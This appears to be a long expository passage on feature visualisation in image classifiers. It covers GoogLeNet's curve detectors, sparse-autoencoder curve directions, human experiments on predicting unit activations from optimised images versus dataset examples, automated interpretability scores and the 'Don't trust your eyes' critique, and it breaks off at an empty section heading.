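Every optimised image for the ten channels shows a curve, even with the diversity term that revealed cats, foxes and cars for unit 55 of mixed4e. If one of the channels responded about equally to something else, that would probably have appeared too. The search could still miss something that activates a channel more weakly, because it favours strong activations.

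The images also show two details that the name leaves out. The colours on either side of the curve tend to be opposites, and short lines stick out from it at right angles, which *Curve Detectors* calls combing. These lines may help with wheels and clock faces, where spokes or marks meet a curved rim. They may also be a side effect of how the network builds its line detectors. *Curve Detectors* lists several such explanations but doesn't clearly favour any of them.

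For photographs, the authors concentrated on channel 379. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it is positive in only 11% of cases. They sampled photographs from the whole range of values:

| Value before the ReLU | Typical photographs |
|---|---|
| Highest | Curves like the one in the optimised image |
| Slightly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect |
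| Near zero | Straight lines or no arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Most negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

A curve at the wrong angle therefore lowers the value further than having no curve at all. After the ReLU this difference disappears.

Many of the photographs with the highest values show clocks, so channel 379 could have been a clock detector. To check, the authors multiplied each activation in mixed3a by its weight to channel 379, which gives its contribution to the response. They then optimised images for the whole set of contributions. These images showed curves, which suggests that the curved parts of the clocks caused the response.

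### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Drawings allow a more direct test, because they can contain a curve and nothing else. One experiment varied the angle and curvature of drawn curves and measured each channel's activation. The drawings that activated a channel most raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The curves in these drawings had an angle and curvature close to those in the channel's optimised image. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

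Such extreme values show what activates a channel, although few photographs contain anything so clear-cut. The experiment is most useful for showing how the response changes with the curve. Tightly curved lines activated a channel over a wider range of angles than gentle ones, because a tight curve contains more angles. An arc 90 pixels long turns through 172 degrees if its radius is 30 pixels, 86 degrees if it is 60, and only 17 degrees if it is 300.

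The detectors tolerate a wide range of radii, but barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. Similar fragility appeared as early as the Gabor family in conv2d1. A channel can therefore respond to most drawings as its name suggests, but not to a particular one.

"Curve Detectors" also tests whether the channels respond to any shape at a suitable angle. Straight edges activate them weakly within a narrow range of angles, and a straight edge is the limiting case of a curve with an infinite radius. When two straight lines meet at a corner, a channel responds if either line matches part of its preferred curve, and most strongly if both do. Each step of rounding the corner raises the channel's maximum response. This supports the name "curve" over "corner" or "edge", although the response changes gradually between these shapes.

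The rotation experiment also used photographs. Photographs that activated one detector were rotated, and the activations of the whole family were recorded. Each channel's response formed a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred angle, and as one channel's response faded, the next one's grew. The ten preferred angles are not evenly spaced. If they were, they would be 36 degrees apart, and every curve would be within 18 degrees of one.

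### How much else the channel responds to

The drawings show that the channels respond to curves, but they don't show whether the channels also respond to many other things. Checking this requires looking at everything that activates a channel, including the weak responses, which are by far the most common.

Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, labelled more than 800 photographs for channel 379 without seeing their activations. The sample included a fixed number of photographs from each 100-unit range of activation, so the rare strong responses were well represented. He sorted the photographs into curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from the channel's preferred orientation, and images without a curve. Activations differed clearly between the labels, and the strong responses were highly selective for curves.

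The verdict depends heavily on how we count the weak responses. Apart from the 11% of cases that activate the channel, the numbers in this example are invented:

| Response | Patches out of 10,000 | Average activation | Share showing curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,900 | 0 | 5% |
| Weak | 1,000 | 50 | 40% |
| Strong | 100 | 400 | 90% |

Curves appear in 90% of the patches that strongly activate this channel, but in only 45% of all the patches that activate it. Nearly half of the curves in the sample don't activate it at all. If we weight each patch by its activation, the weak responses add up to 50,000 and the strong ones to 40,000, and curves account for 62% of the total.

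*Curve Detectors* prefers the weighted measure because it estimates how much each kind of image influences the rest of the network. For channel 379, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. The paper doesn't report what share of all curves the channel detects, because there are so many silent patches that even a low rate of labelling errors among them would badly distort the result. In the example, wrongly labelling 2% of the silent patches as curves would add 178 curves, about twice as many as there are among the strong responses.

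The remaining 45% is the weakest point in the case for the name. Cammarata and his colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activate the channel. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages and could no longer tell subtle curves from illusions. When the team optimised images for the contributions from mixed3a, as they had for the clocks, they found subtle curves in many of the supposedly unrelated photographs.

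But this isn't an independent check. Channel 379 gets its main positive input from earlier curve and line detectors, so an image of those inputs will tend to show curves and lines even if the earlier detectors responded to noise. Labels from a second person would be better evidence. *Zoom In* concludes more cautiously that if anything else activates the channels, it is rare or has a weaker effect.

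### The weights and a hand-written copy

The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on which photographs or drawings someone chose. The earlier layer, mixed3a, has cruder curve detectors, and each connects to a curve detector in mixed3b through a 5×5 grid of weights. When the two detectors prefer the same angle, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve. The mixed3b detector therefore adds up evidence for small pieces of curve along a longer arc. When the mixed3a detector prefers the opposite angle, the weights along the arc are negative, which fits the very low values for curves turned the wrong way.

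Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show these grids for four curve detectors 90 degrees apart. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred angle. They chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so other curve detectors in the family may look less tidy. The weights also don't entirely rule out that the neurons detect something else as well. *Zoom In* reports no sign of this, but it mentions many smaller weights whose role was unclear.

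Another test of the name is how later layers use the channels. The triangle detectors failed this test, but the curve detectors mostly feed channels for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. For example, a large circle detector in mixed4a combines curves at different angles.

The name becomes harder to apply in mixed4a. Channel 406 there looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so *Curve Detectors* calls it a detector for tilted circles instead. The paper uses it as an example of how subjective such names can be.

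In the most demanding test, one of the researchers built the detectors from the description alone, setting the weights by hand without looking at GoogLeNet's. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but much of it repeats the same pattern at different angles, so the researcher did not have to design each weight separately. Gabor filters feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and small curve detectors, and these feed the full curve detectors.

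*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) compared the hand-written detectors with the learned ones on drawn curves. The hand-written detectors approximately reproduced the learned detectors' responses across a range of radii and angles, but were less robust to changes in colour and texture. The description therefore seems to capture how the network detects the shape, but to miss some of what makes the learned detectors robust to those changes. The match alone doesn't prove that both circuits work the same way, since different weights can give similar outputs, but the curved patterns in GoogLeNet's weights make it more likely.

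Olah and colleagues also trained a new network whose design forced half its channels to come in sixteen rotated copies. It classified photographs very badly, but its mixed3b had curve detectors too. The evidence that the family is natural is that curves were among the features the network learned. The sixteen copies are not evidence either way, because the design forced them.

### Curves that no single channel shows

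The claim that the family covers every angle is only roughly true. *Curve Detectors* plots the ten channels' responses around a circle, and the plot has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. According to the paper, double-curve channels such as unit 359 help fill the gaps.

The double-curve channels weren't counted as members of the family. This makes the other claims easier to defend, because the ten channels were partly chosen for having one meaning. The tests show that the name "curve detector" fits these ten, but they can't show that the network keeps its information about curves in channels like these.

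Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to look for the missing angles in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, then repeated the drawn-curve experiment on the directions the autoencoder learned. Some directions closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at angles for which no single channel was a curve detector.

A layer can represent a curve without having a channel for it. Suppose one channel responds to curves at 20 and 200 degrees, and another to curves at 20 and 110 degrees. Each gives 1 for its two angles and 0 otherwise. Their sum is 2 for a curve at 20 degrees and at most 1 for any other curve, so a later unit that adds the two outputs and a constant of −1 would respond only to the curve at 20 degrees. Someone who looked at the channels separately would see that each responds to two angles, and would find no detector for 20 degrees alone.

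The claim of full coverage therefore fits the layer better than it fits the ten channels. The extra directions don't contradict the tests of channel 379, which still responds to curves at its own angle. But a list of channels leaves out some of what the layer detects, even for the family that people had studied most closely.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey. The evidence for the new curve features comes from drawings, photographs and optimised images, and doesn't cover the weights that build the features or how later layers use them. Restricting the study to one branch probably mattered less for curves than for other features, because in a later autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b, the directions most concentrated in the 5×5 branch were disproportionately curve detectors.

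### A ring of curves

The new detectors raise the question of how many curve features there are, which may depend on the method used to find them. Suppose the network represents a curve's angle θ by a point on a ring, with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). An autoencoder that uses one direction at a time can match the point exactly only if it has a direction for that angle. If the nearest direction is δ degrees away, the remaining error is sin δ.

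| Evenly spaced directions | Largest gap to the nearest one | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18° | 0.31 |
| 20 | 9° | 0.16 |
| 40 | 4.5° | 0.08 |

A larger autoencoder can keep reducing the error by adding "new" curve detectors, although the ring stays the same. Two coordinates would describe every angle without error. A detector for any preferred angle φ can be calculated from them:

ReLU(cos φ × cos θ + sin φ × sin θ − c)

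The first two terms add up to cos(θ − φ), which is highest when the curve is at the preferred angle. With c = 0.5, the detector responds to curves less than 60 degrees from that angle, and its response falls smoothly on either side, much like the bumps in the rotation experiment.

*Structuring Sparsity* argues that GoogLeNet's curve detectors read from one continuous shape of this kind. The paper's autoencoder keeps or drops each block of directions as a whole, based on the combined size of the block's values. For a curve block, this size indicates whether a curve is present, and the ratios between the values indicate the curve's angle.

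The paper first tested the method on artificial data made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder and 99% for the best possible result. The data was designed to fit the block method's assumptions, so this test shows that the method can find such shapes when they are present, but doesn't show whether GoogLeNet contains them. The evidence for the curve ring is the earlier test, in which a single block covered every angle.

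The ring also need not be flat. In DINOv3, a newer vision model, the paper's blocks typically used two to four dimensions. The extra dimensions can hold parts that vary faster than the angle itself, such as the cos 2θ part described earlier. For example, a channel that computes ReLU(0.5 + cos θ + cos 2θ) gives 2.5 for a curve at its preferred angle, 0 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 180 degrees. With a quarter as much of the cos 2θ part, it gives 1.75, 0.25 and 0 at the same angles, so the response at 180 degrees disappears.

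*Curve Detectors* had found these weaker responses, which it calls echoes, in the curve detectors of conv2d2 and mixed3a but not in the ten in mixed3b. The ring can explain an early curve detector's echo without giving the detector a second meaning, because both responses can come from the same representation of angle.

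## Experiments on what people learn from the images

Specialists spent months testing the curve detectors, but most people who use feature visualisation look at a few images of a channel and form an idea of what it detects without testing it. Since 2020, researchers have measured how much people learn this way by asking them to predict how a unit responds to photographs they haven't seen.

### The prediction task

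One side of the screen shows reference images that strongly activate a unit, and the other shows reference images that give it very low values. Two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, appear between them, and the participant says which activates the unit more. The reference images can be either optimised images or dataset examples. Participants never have to name what the unit detects, so people who know nothing about neural networks can take part.

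The unit is usually a whole channel, averaged over the image. In the GoogLeNet experiments, the researchers took its value before the ReLU, because many photographs would tie at 0 after the ReLU and it would be hard to tell which of them the channel responds to least.

Guessing gives 50%, so the accuracies look higher than what participants actually know. If they know the answer in a share k of trials and guess in the rest, then

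accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

An accuracy of 82% corresponds to k = 64%, and an accuracy of 60% to k = 20%. Real participants also have hunches, so these values are only a rough guide.

### Optimised images against photographs in GoogLeNet

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) gave this task to ten people familiar with convolutional networks. They used 45 channels from GoogLeNet's nine inception modules and made the optimised images with the 2017 method, including its diversity term. In each trial, participants saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images.

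Participants were right 82% (±4 points) of the time with optimised images and 92% (±2 points) with dataset examples, where the margins are two standard errors. Without reference images, they were close to chance. With dataset examples, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the dataset examples as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better.

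A second experiment used 80 channels and 23 participants, 13 of whom had no experience with convolutional networks. It also varied how many reference images participants saw.

| Reference images | Accuracy with optimised images | Accuracy with dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72% | 91% |

Dataset examples also did better in the two other arrangements, which showed one image of each kind or nine strongly activating images alone. Participants' experience made no significant difference. The additional images raised accuracy by 18 points for dataset examples but only 8 for optimised images, perhaps because several photographs with different backgrounds help people rule out things that appear in one of them by chance.

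Participants rated how intuitive the optimised images were for three channels, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was roughly neutral, but ratings varied widely between people. A few said the images were exhausting to understand. The optimised images usually activated a channel about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so participants had to judge the photographs using much more extreme images as a guide.

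### Whether the task favours photographs

The best defence of optimised images is that this test favours dataset examples. Suppose a channel responds to fur, and the photographs that activate it most show dogs on lawns. A participant then has to choose between two new photographs, one of a lorry and one of another dog on a lawn. Even a participant who wrongly thinks that the channel detects grass will choose the dog. Optimisation was meant to separate the fur from the grass, but a test in which the two always appear together can't show whether it helped people do so.

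This is a serious concern because, in the first experiment, the reference photographs and the strongly activating test photograph for each channel came from the same group, roughly the top 110 of 50,000.

Borowski and colleagues answer that natural images are the right test because people mainly want to explain how networks behave on them. That is fair if the aim is to predict a channel's response to ordinary photographs. But the test doesn't show whether participants learned what causes the response, because a participant who wrongly thinks the channel responds to grass still gets full marks.

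### Covering part of a photograph

In a follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tried to test causal understanding directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different part. One patch was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. In the example above, a participant who thought the channel responded to grass would choose wrongly, because covering the dog would lower the activation and covering the lawn would not.

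The study used 18 channels, one from the 3×3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each inception module. It had five conditions, with 50 online participants in each:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% (68% in the paper's abstract) |
| Dataset examples | 66–67% |
| Five dataset examples and four optimised images | 66–67% |
| Dataset examples blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
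| None | 60% |

Participants did significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, but the kinds did not differ significantly from one another. The two researchers who designed the task also took it and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. Simple rules that ignored the reference images also did fairly well. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose patch covered the less varied area.

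This study only partly answers the objection. It tests an intervention, and optimised images no longer had the clear disadvantage seen in the original task. But they had no clear advantage either, even though they are supposed to help people separate causes from correlates.

The lack of a difference is hard to interpret because the task may not be sensitive enough to detect one. The blurred photographs made the important part of each reference image easy to find, yet they helped no more than ordinary photographs. If such a strong hint didn't raise accuracy, a better understanding of causes might not have either.

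The patches were also coarse, each 90 pixels wide and covering about a sixth of the image, which is enough to hide a dog's eyes and snout together. Because the chosen positions had the largest and smallest effects, many trials probably compared an important area with an unimportant one, such as the background. A finer test would cover two plausible causes separately, or put fur on something that isn't an animal.

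Some channels were much easier than others. Participants did very well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored below chance on another. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two copies' activations differed more, so part of the difficulty came from trials in which the choice of patch had little effect on the channel's activation.

### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the original task again to test whether larger networks had become easier to understand. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Two had first been trained on 400 million images with captions. At least 63 online participants passed the quality checks for each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

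Accuracy with dataset examples was about 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were harder. Optimised images were less helpful than dataset examples for all seven networks where the researchers tried them. They left out the two vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make optimised images for them.

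The settings for the optimised images may have affected this comparison. The 2017 settings had been tuned for GoogLeNet, so Zimmermann and colleagues searched for new ones for each unit. They used the largest diversity weight that still produced images that activated the unit at least as strongly as the best photographs did. Since the diversity term can add details that don't matter to the unit, a large weight may have made some images harder to interpret. But the 2020 study used the published settings on GoogLeNet and found the same order, so the settings can't be the whole explanation.

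One network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its optimised images helped participants substantially more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the suspicion that the noise in optimised images is related to adversarial examples. Dataset examples still helped far more for this network too.

The researchers then made the task harder, using units from two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the reference images but replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and matching ones from the low end. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 in 100 others do, but in a training set of 1.2 million, about 12,000 photographs activate it more. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were dataset examples, and almost to chance when they were optimised images.

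This result matters more for everyday use than which of the two methods did better. Both kinds of reference image show what activates a unit most strongly, and people could not use that knowledge to judge activations far below the maximum. Most of a unit's activations are weaker still, as the curve detectors showed.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the harder photographs might reflect a different kind of behaviour. For 15 GoogLeNet units, the distribution of activations had a single smooth peak, which they take as a sign that the same behaviour continues down the range. This is weak evidence, because a channel's responses to cats and to cars could overlap and still form a single peak.

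### Choosing by elimination

A participant can also choose correctly by ruling out the wrong photograph. If the weakly activating reference images all show maize and one of the new photographs does too, the participant can pick the other one without knowing what activates the unit.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues measured this effect in two of the networks from the 2023 study. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range, which show almost nothing about what activates it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50% but was 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants).

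The baseline therefore differs between networks, which can change their ranking. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so the transformer seems slightly easier to understand. Small differences between networks in the original task are poor evidence about which one people understand better.

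Elimination probably doesn't explain why dataset examples beat optimised images. Borowski and colleagues also tested participants without weakly activating reference images, and dataset examples still worked better. Participants who saw a single image answered correctly 73% of the time with a dataset example and 64% with an optimised image.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Experiments with people are expensive. The 2023 study cost about $12,000 and covered fewer than 800 units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel had a program do the task instead.

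The program measures how similar two images are with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of similarity. It calculates each new photograph's average similarity to the strongly activating references, and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The right answer should have the larger result. If d is the result for the right answer minus the result for the wrong one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

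p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd))

The constant α sets how confident the program is. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials with different photographs. Here is a made-up trial:

| New photograph | Similarity to strong references | Similarity to weak references | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

In this trial, d is 0.4. The paper gives α as 0.16, but if the similarities are cosines, as the paper describes them, d can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would mean p could never exceed 65%. The paper reports average scores of 99% for some units, so the program probably divides d by 0.16 instead, which gives a plausible 92% in this trial.

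Across the units from the 2023 study, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allowed. The researchers also used the program to choose the untested units it predicted would be the 42 easiest and 42 hardest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and tested 236 people on them. Accuracy was highest for the units predicted to be easiest and lowest for those predicted to be hardest.

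The program only compares the overall look of images, without any information about what a unit detects, yet it predicts very well which units people find easy. People may use a better strategy that happens to give similar results, but the task can evidently be done by matching appearances. This strengthens the objection that the task favours dataset examples, since photographs look more like other photographs than optimised images do.

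Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, mostly with dataset examples as the references. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. The averages differed mainly because some networks had many more units that scored close to chance. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

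A high score doesn't show that a unit has learned anything useful. A ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training set, then declined while the network's accuracy kept improving. The researchers suggest that training first produces simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

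*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* proposes other automatic measures, including one for how easily a person can see the common theme in a unit's example images. It checks three of these measures against people's judgements.

### Hand-picked and random units

Published examples of feature visualisation often show unusually clear units, so how a study chooses its units could affect its results.

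| Study | How the researchers chose the units |
|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 36 at random, one from each branch of each inception module, and 9 by hand |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | 80 at random, from all four branches of every second inception module |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021 | 18 at random, from two branches of each inception module |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | 84 per network, by drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it |
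| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024 | Nearly all units for the automatic scores, and the easiest and hardest for the human check |

Only the first experiment of 2020 compares hand-picked channels with random ones. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant for either kind of reference image. Even on the hand-picked channels, participants did better with dataset examples than with optimised images.

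This result is somewhat reassuring that the published examples aren't wildly unrepresentative, but an experiment with nine channels and ten participants could easily have missed a moderate difference. Seven of the nine channels came from the selection in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, and the researchers had to choose the other two themselves. All nine were in pooling branches, while the random channels came from all four branches, so the comparison mixes the effect of choosing by hand with the effect of the branch. The 2021 study also used hand-picked units, but only in deliberately obvious trials that checked whether participants were paying attention, so the results for those units can't be compared with the results for the random ones.

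### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

In the original task, people did better with dataset examples than with optimised images, but these results date from 2020 and 2023 and mostly concern images made with the 2017 method. Later studies have improved on those images without repeating the full comparison. *Sparks of Explainability* reports a version of the covering task with 174 participants and units from the output layers of three networks. Participants predicted the effect of the patch better with images from MACO, the later and stricter method, than with 2017-style images. The control group saw no reference images, so the result doesn't show whether MACO's images would help more than photographs. *VITAL* (2025) also used a covering task to compare visualisation methods.

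Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people could not solve by elimination. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a unit to respond. In the other, they described in their own words what the unit represents. The units were directions that sparse autoencoders had found in the last layers of six vision transformers. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

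In the clicking task, a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Four models of a similar size, trained in more general ways, scored between 71 and 80, and people's descriptions of these models' units also agreed less with one another. Units were easier to understand in models where they responded to small, well-defined areas.

Across six models, the correlation between the clicking scores and accuracy on ImageNet was −0.48, about the same as for the automatic scores across hundreds of networks. With so few models, this correlation could easily be chance, but six models are also too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that how easily people understand a model has nothing to do with how well it performs.

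Participants saw an optimised image together with nine photographs and maps of where the unit responded in each, so the study can't show how much the optimised image contributed. The study also found that people judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about the units of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, although its units had the lowest scores in the clicking task.

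## Whether optimised images are processed as photographs are

People may predict a unit's activations better from photographs than from optimised images because the two kinds of image can activate the unit strongly through different channels in the layers before it. An optimised image could therefore show a way of activating the unit that photographs hardly ever use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proposed a check for this and ran it on GoogLeNet.

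### Comparing activations layer by layer

The check uses the network's output units because each has a known function. Photographs of cats should share some features, such as paws and fur, and so activate some of the same channels in the layers before the "cat" unit. If the optimised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of those channels too.

In each layer, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations for three kinds of pair:

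- two photographs of the same class;
- two photographs of different classes;
- a photograph and an optimised image for its class.

They measured similarity with Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranking of the numbers in two lists and ignores their size. The lists (9, 1, 4) and (50, 2, 7) have a correlation of 1, because the first number is the largest in both and the second is the smallest. This suits optimised images, which often produce much larger activations than photographs do. The other two measures they tried, Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same overall result.

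The first two kinds of pair set the scale for the third:

score = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_opt is the average similarity between photographs and optimised images of the same class, s_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that an optimised image of a cat resembles a photograph of a cat as closely as another cat photograph does, and a score of 0 means that it resembles it no more closely than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

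Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and calculated only a fraction of the possible comparisons. Comparing every pair of validation photographs in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

The score was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may differ from a photograph in fine detail, but they expect the two to be similar in the middle and later layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They conclude that the optimised images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

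Optimised images look unlike anything in the training set, so they might score badly only because they are unfamiliar. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for most networks, and from NINCO, which shows only things outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, activations were still much more similar between photographs of the same NINCO class than between optimised images and ImageNet photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, although optimised images may be less like the training set than anything in NINCO.

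### How much the check covers

The scores for early layers are less certain than those for later ones. The comparison treats each position separately, so the first layer gives 802,816 numbers (64 channels on a grid of 112 by 112). Two photographs of cats rarely have edges in exactly the same places, so s_same may be only slightly above s_diff. If they are 0.15 and 0.10, an optimised image with a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.2, and one with 0.12 scores 0.4. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01.

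Layout could also lower the optimised images' scores, though it has little to do with how the network recognises cats. Photographers tend to put the cat in the middle, while an optimised image often repeats parts of a cat all over, so the two kinds of image could activate the same channels in different places. Averaging each channel over its positions before the comparison would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

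The images also came from Lucent, whose default run is much shorter than the published one. The result therefore applies most directly to class images made with one set of settings for one network. It doesn't cover images for channels in the middle of the network, such as the curve detectors, where drawings and weights also support the name. Still, a score near 0 through most of the layers is a bad result for images meant to isolate what the network responds to.

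A high score would not prove that an image is reliable either. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic optimised image of a cow on grass would pass the check, because the network would process it like the photographs, but it would lead people to wrongly call the unit a cow detector. Geirhos and colleagues give this example and describe their check as necessary but not sufficient.

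### Predicting a unit from its maximum

The second part of the criticism is mathematical and would apply even if the search were perfect. It concerns whether someone who knows which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly each activates it, can predict the unit's activation on a new image.

Let x be the amount of fur in an image, from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

| x | Narrow unit: x⁴ | Broad unit: 1 − (1 − x)⁴ |
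|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.938 |
| 0.75 | 0.316 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The narrow and broad units both give 0 for an image without fur and 1 for an image full of it, so feature visualisation would produce the same two images for each. Those images would not show how differently the units respond to a photograph that is half fur, which barely activates the narrow unit and almost fully activates the broad one.

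Without further information, the safest prediction is halfway between the minimum and the maximum, because it is never wrong by more than half the unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of function, no method of predicting from the two images can guarantee a smaller error. Their proof uses pairs of functions like the ones above, but made of straight pieces, so that at the midpoint one is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum. Any prediction there is wrong by at least half the range for one of the two functions.

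The table lists the kinds of function they considered.

| What is known about the unit | Can its extremes predict its other activations? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No |
| It consists of straight pieces, as in a ReLU network | No |
| It never falls as its inputs rise | No |
| It is convex (never above a straight line between two of its points) | No, although the guaranteed error may be smaller |
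| Its steepness has a known limit | Only if the limit is low enough |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | Not in general |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes, exactly |
| It is constant | Yes, exactly |

The limit on steepness has to be strict. If the unit's response rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 and can't be steeper than 1, it must follow a straight line, so its extremes determine every value in between. If its steepness can reach 2, the best guaranteed prediction is again halfway between the extremes.

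The result for straight-line functions is surprising because a first-layer unit computes such a function before its ReLU. The earlier three-pixel unit has weights (−1, 2, −1), and another could have weights (−1.9, 2, −0.1). If each pixel is between 0 and 1, both units give their highest value, 2, on the image (0, 1, 0) and their lowest, −2, on (1, 0, 1). But on (1, 1, 0), the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.1. The extremes show the sign of each weight but only partly determine its size.

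These worst-case results show that someone who sees only the extremes has no guarantee of predicting the rest, but they don't show that predictions about real units usually fail. Participants in the experiments with GoogLeNet did better than chance, and Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction. For any unit that a person predicts correctly, there could be another with the same images that the person would get wrong, and nobody currently knows how to tell in advance which of the two they have. Training on photographs may mostly produce units that people can predict. The proofs don't establish whether it does, but people's near-chance accuracy on photographs below the extremes suggests that the problem also arises in practice.

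If simpler functions are easier to predict, people should better understand units that behave more like straight-line functions. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units that people had already judged. They started a search from photographs and measured how sharply the search changed direction from step to step. People's predictions tended to be better for units whose search turned less over the first few steps (correlation −0.36). A second measure, which compared the whole path with a straight line, showed no relation to the predictions (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

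The mathematics is based on the assumption that a person sees only the extremes. Gorton's displays show some of the values in between, with photographs from ten levels of activation, and a channel's weights provide another kind of information. Geirhos and colleagues advise people to combine optimised images with dataset examples, and to use the images to form ideas about a unit, not to confirm them. They also advise against relying on the images to audit a model that another party trained, because someone with access to a network can alter it to make its visualisations misleading.

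### Images drawn by a generator

Researchers had been trying to make optimised images look more like photographs for years before this check existed. One way is to let a second network draw them. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) used an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. The search changes this list instead of the pixels:

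z* = arg max a(G(z))

Here z is the list, G(z) is the image the generator produces from it, and a is the activation of the chosen unit, as before. The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the generator. The final image is G(z*), so it is always one the generator can produce. For output units of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, this method produced images that people could easily interpret.

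The generator may add details that the unit doesn't respond to. Suppose a unit responds only to orange and black stripes, and the generator's training images contained such stripes only on tigers. The optimised image may then show a whole tiger, with eyes and legs that have no effect on the unit. A leg in an image made with the 2017 recipe is much better evidence that the network responds to legs.

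A generator would probably also help an image do well on the layer-by-layer check, since the network would process a realistic tiger much like a photograph of one. This would be the same situation as in the example of the cow on grass.

### Natural magnitudes with free phases

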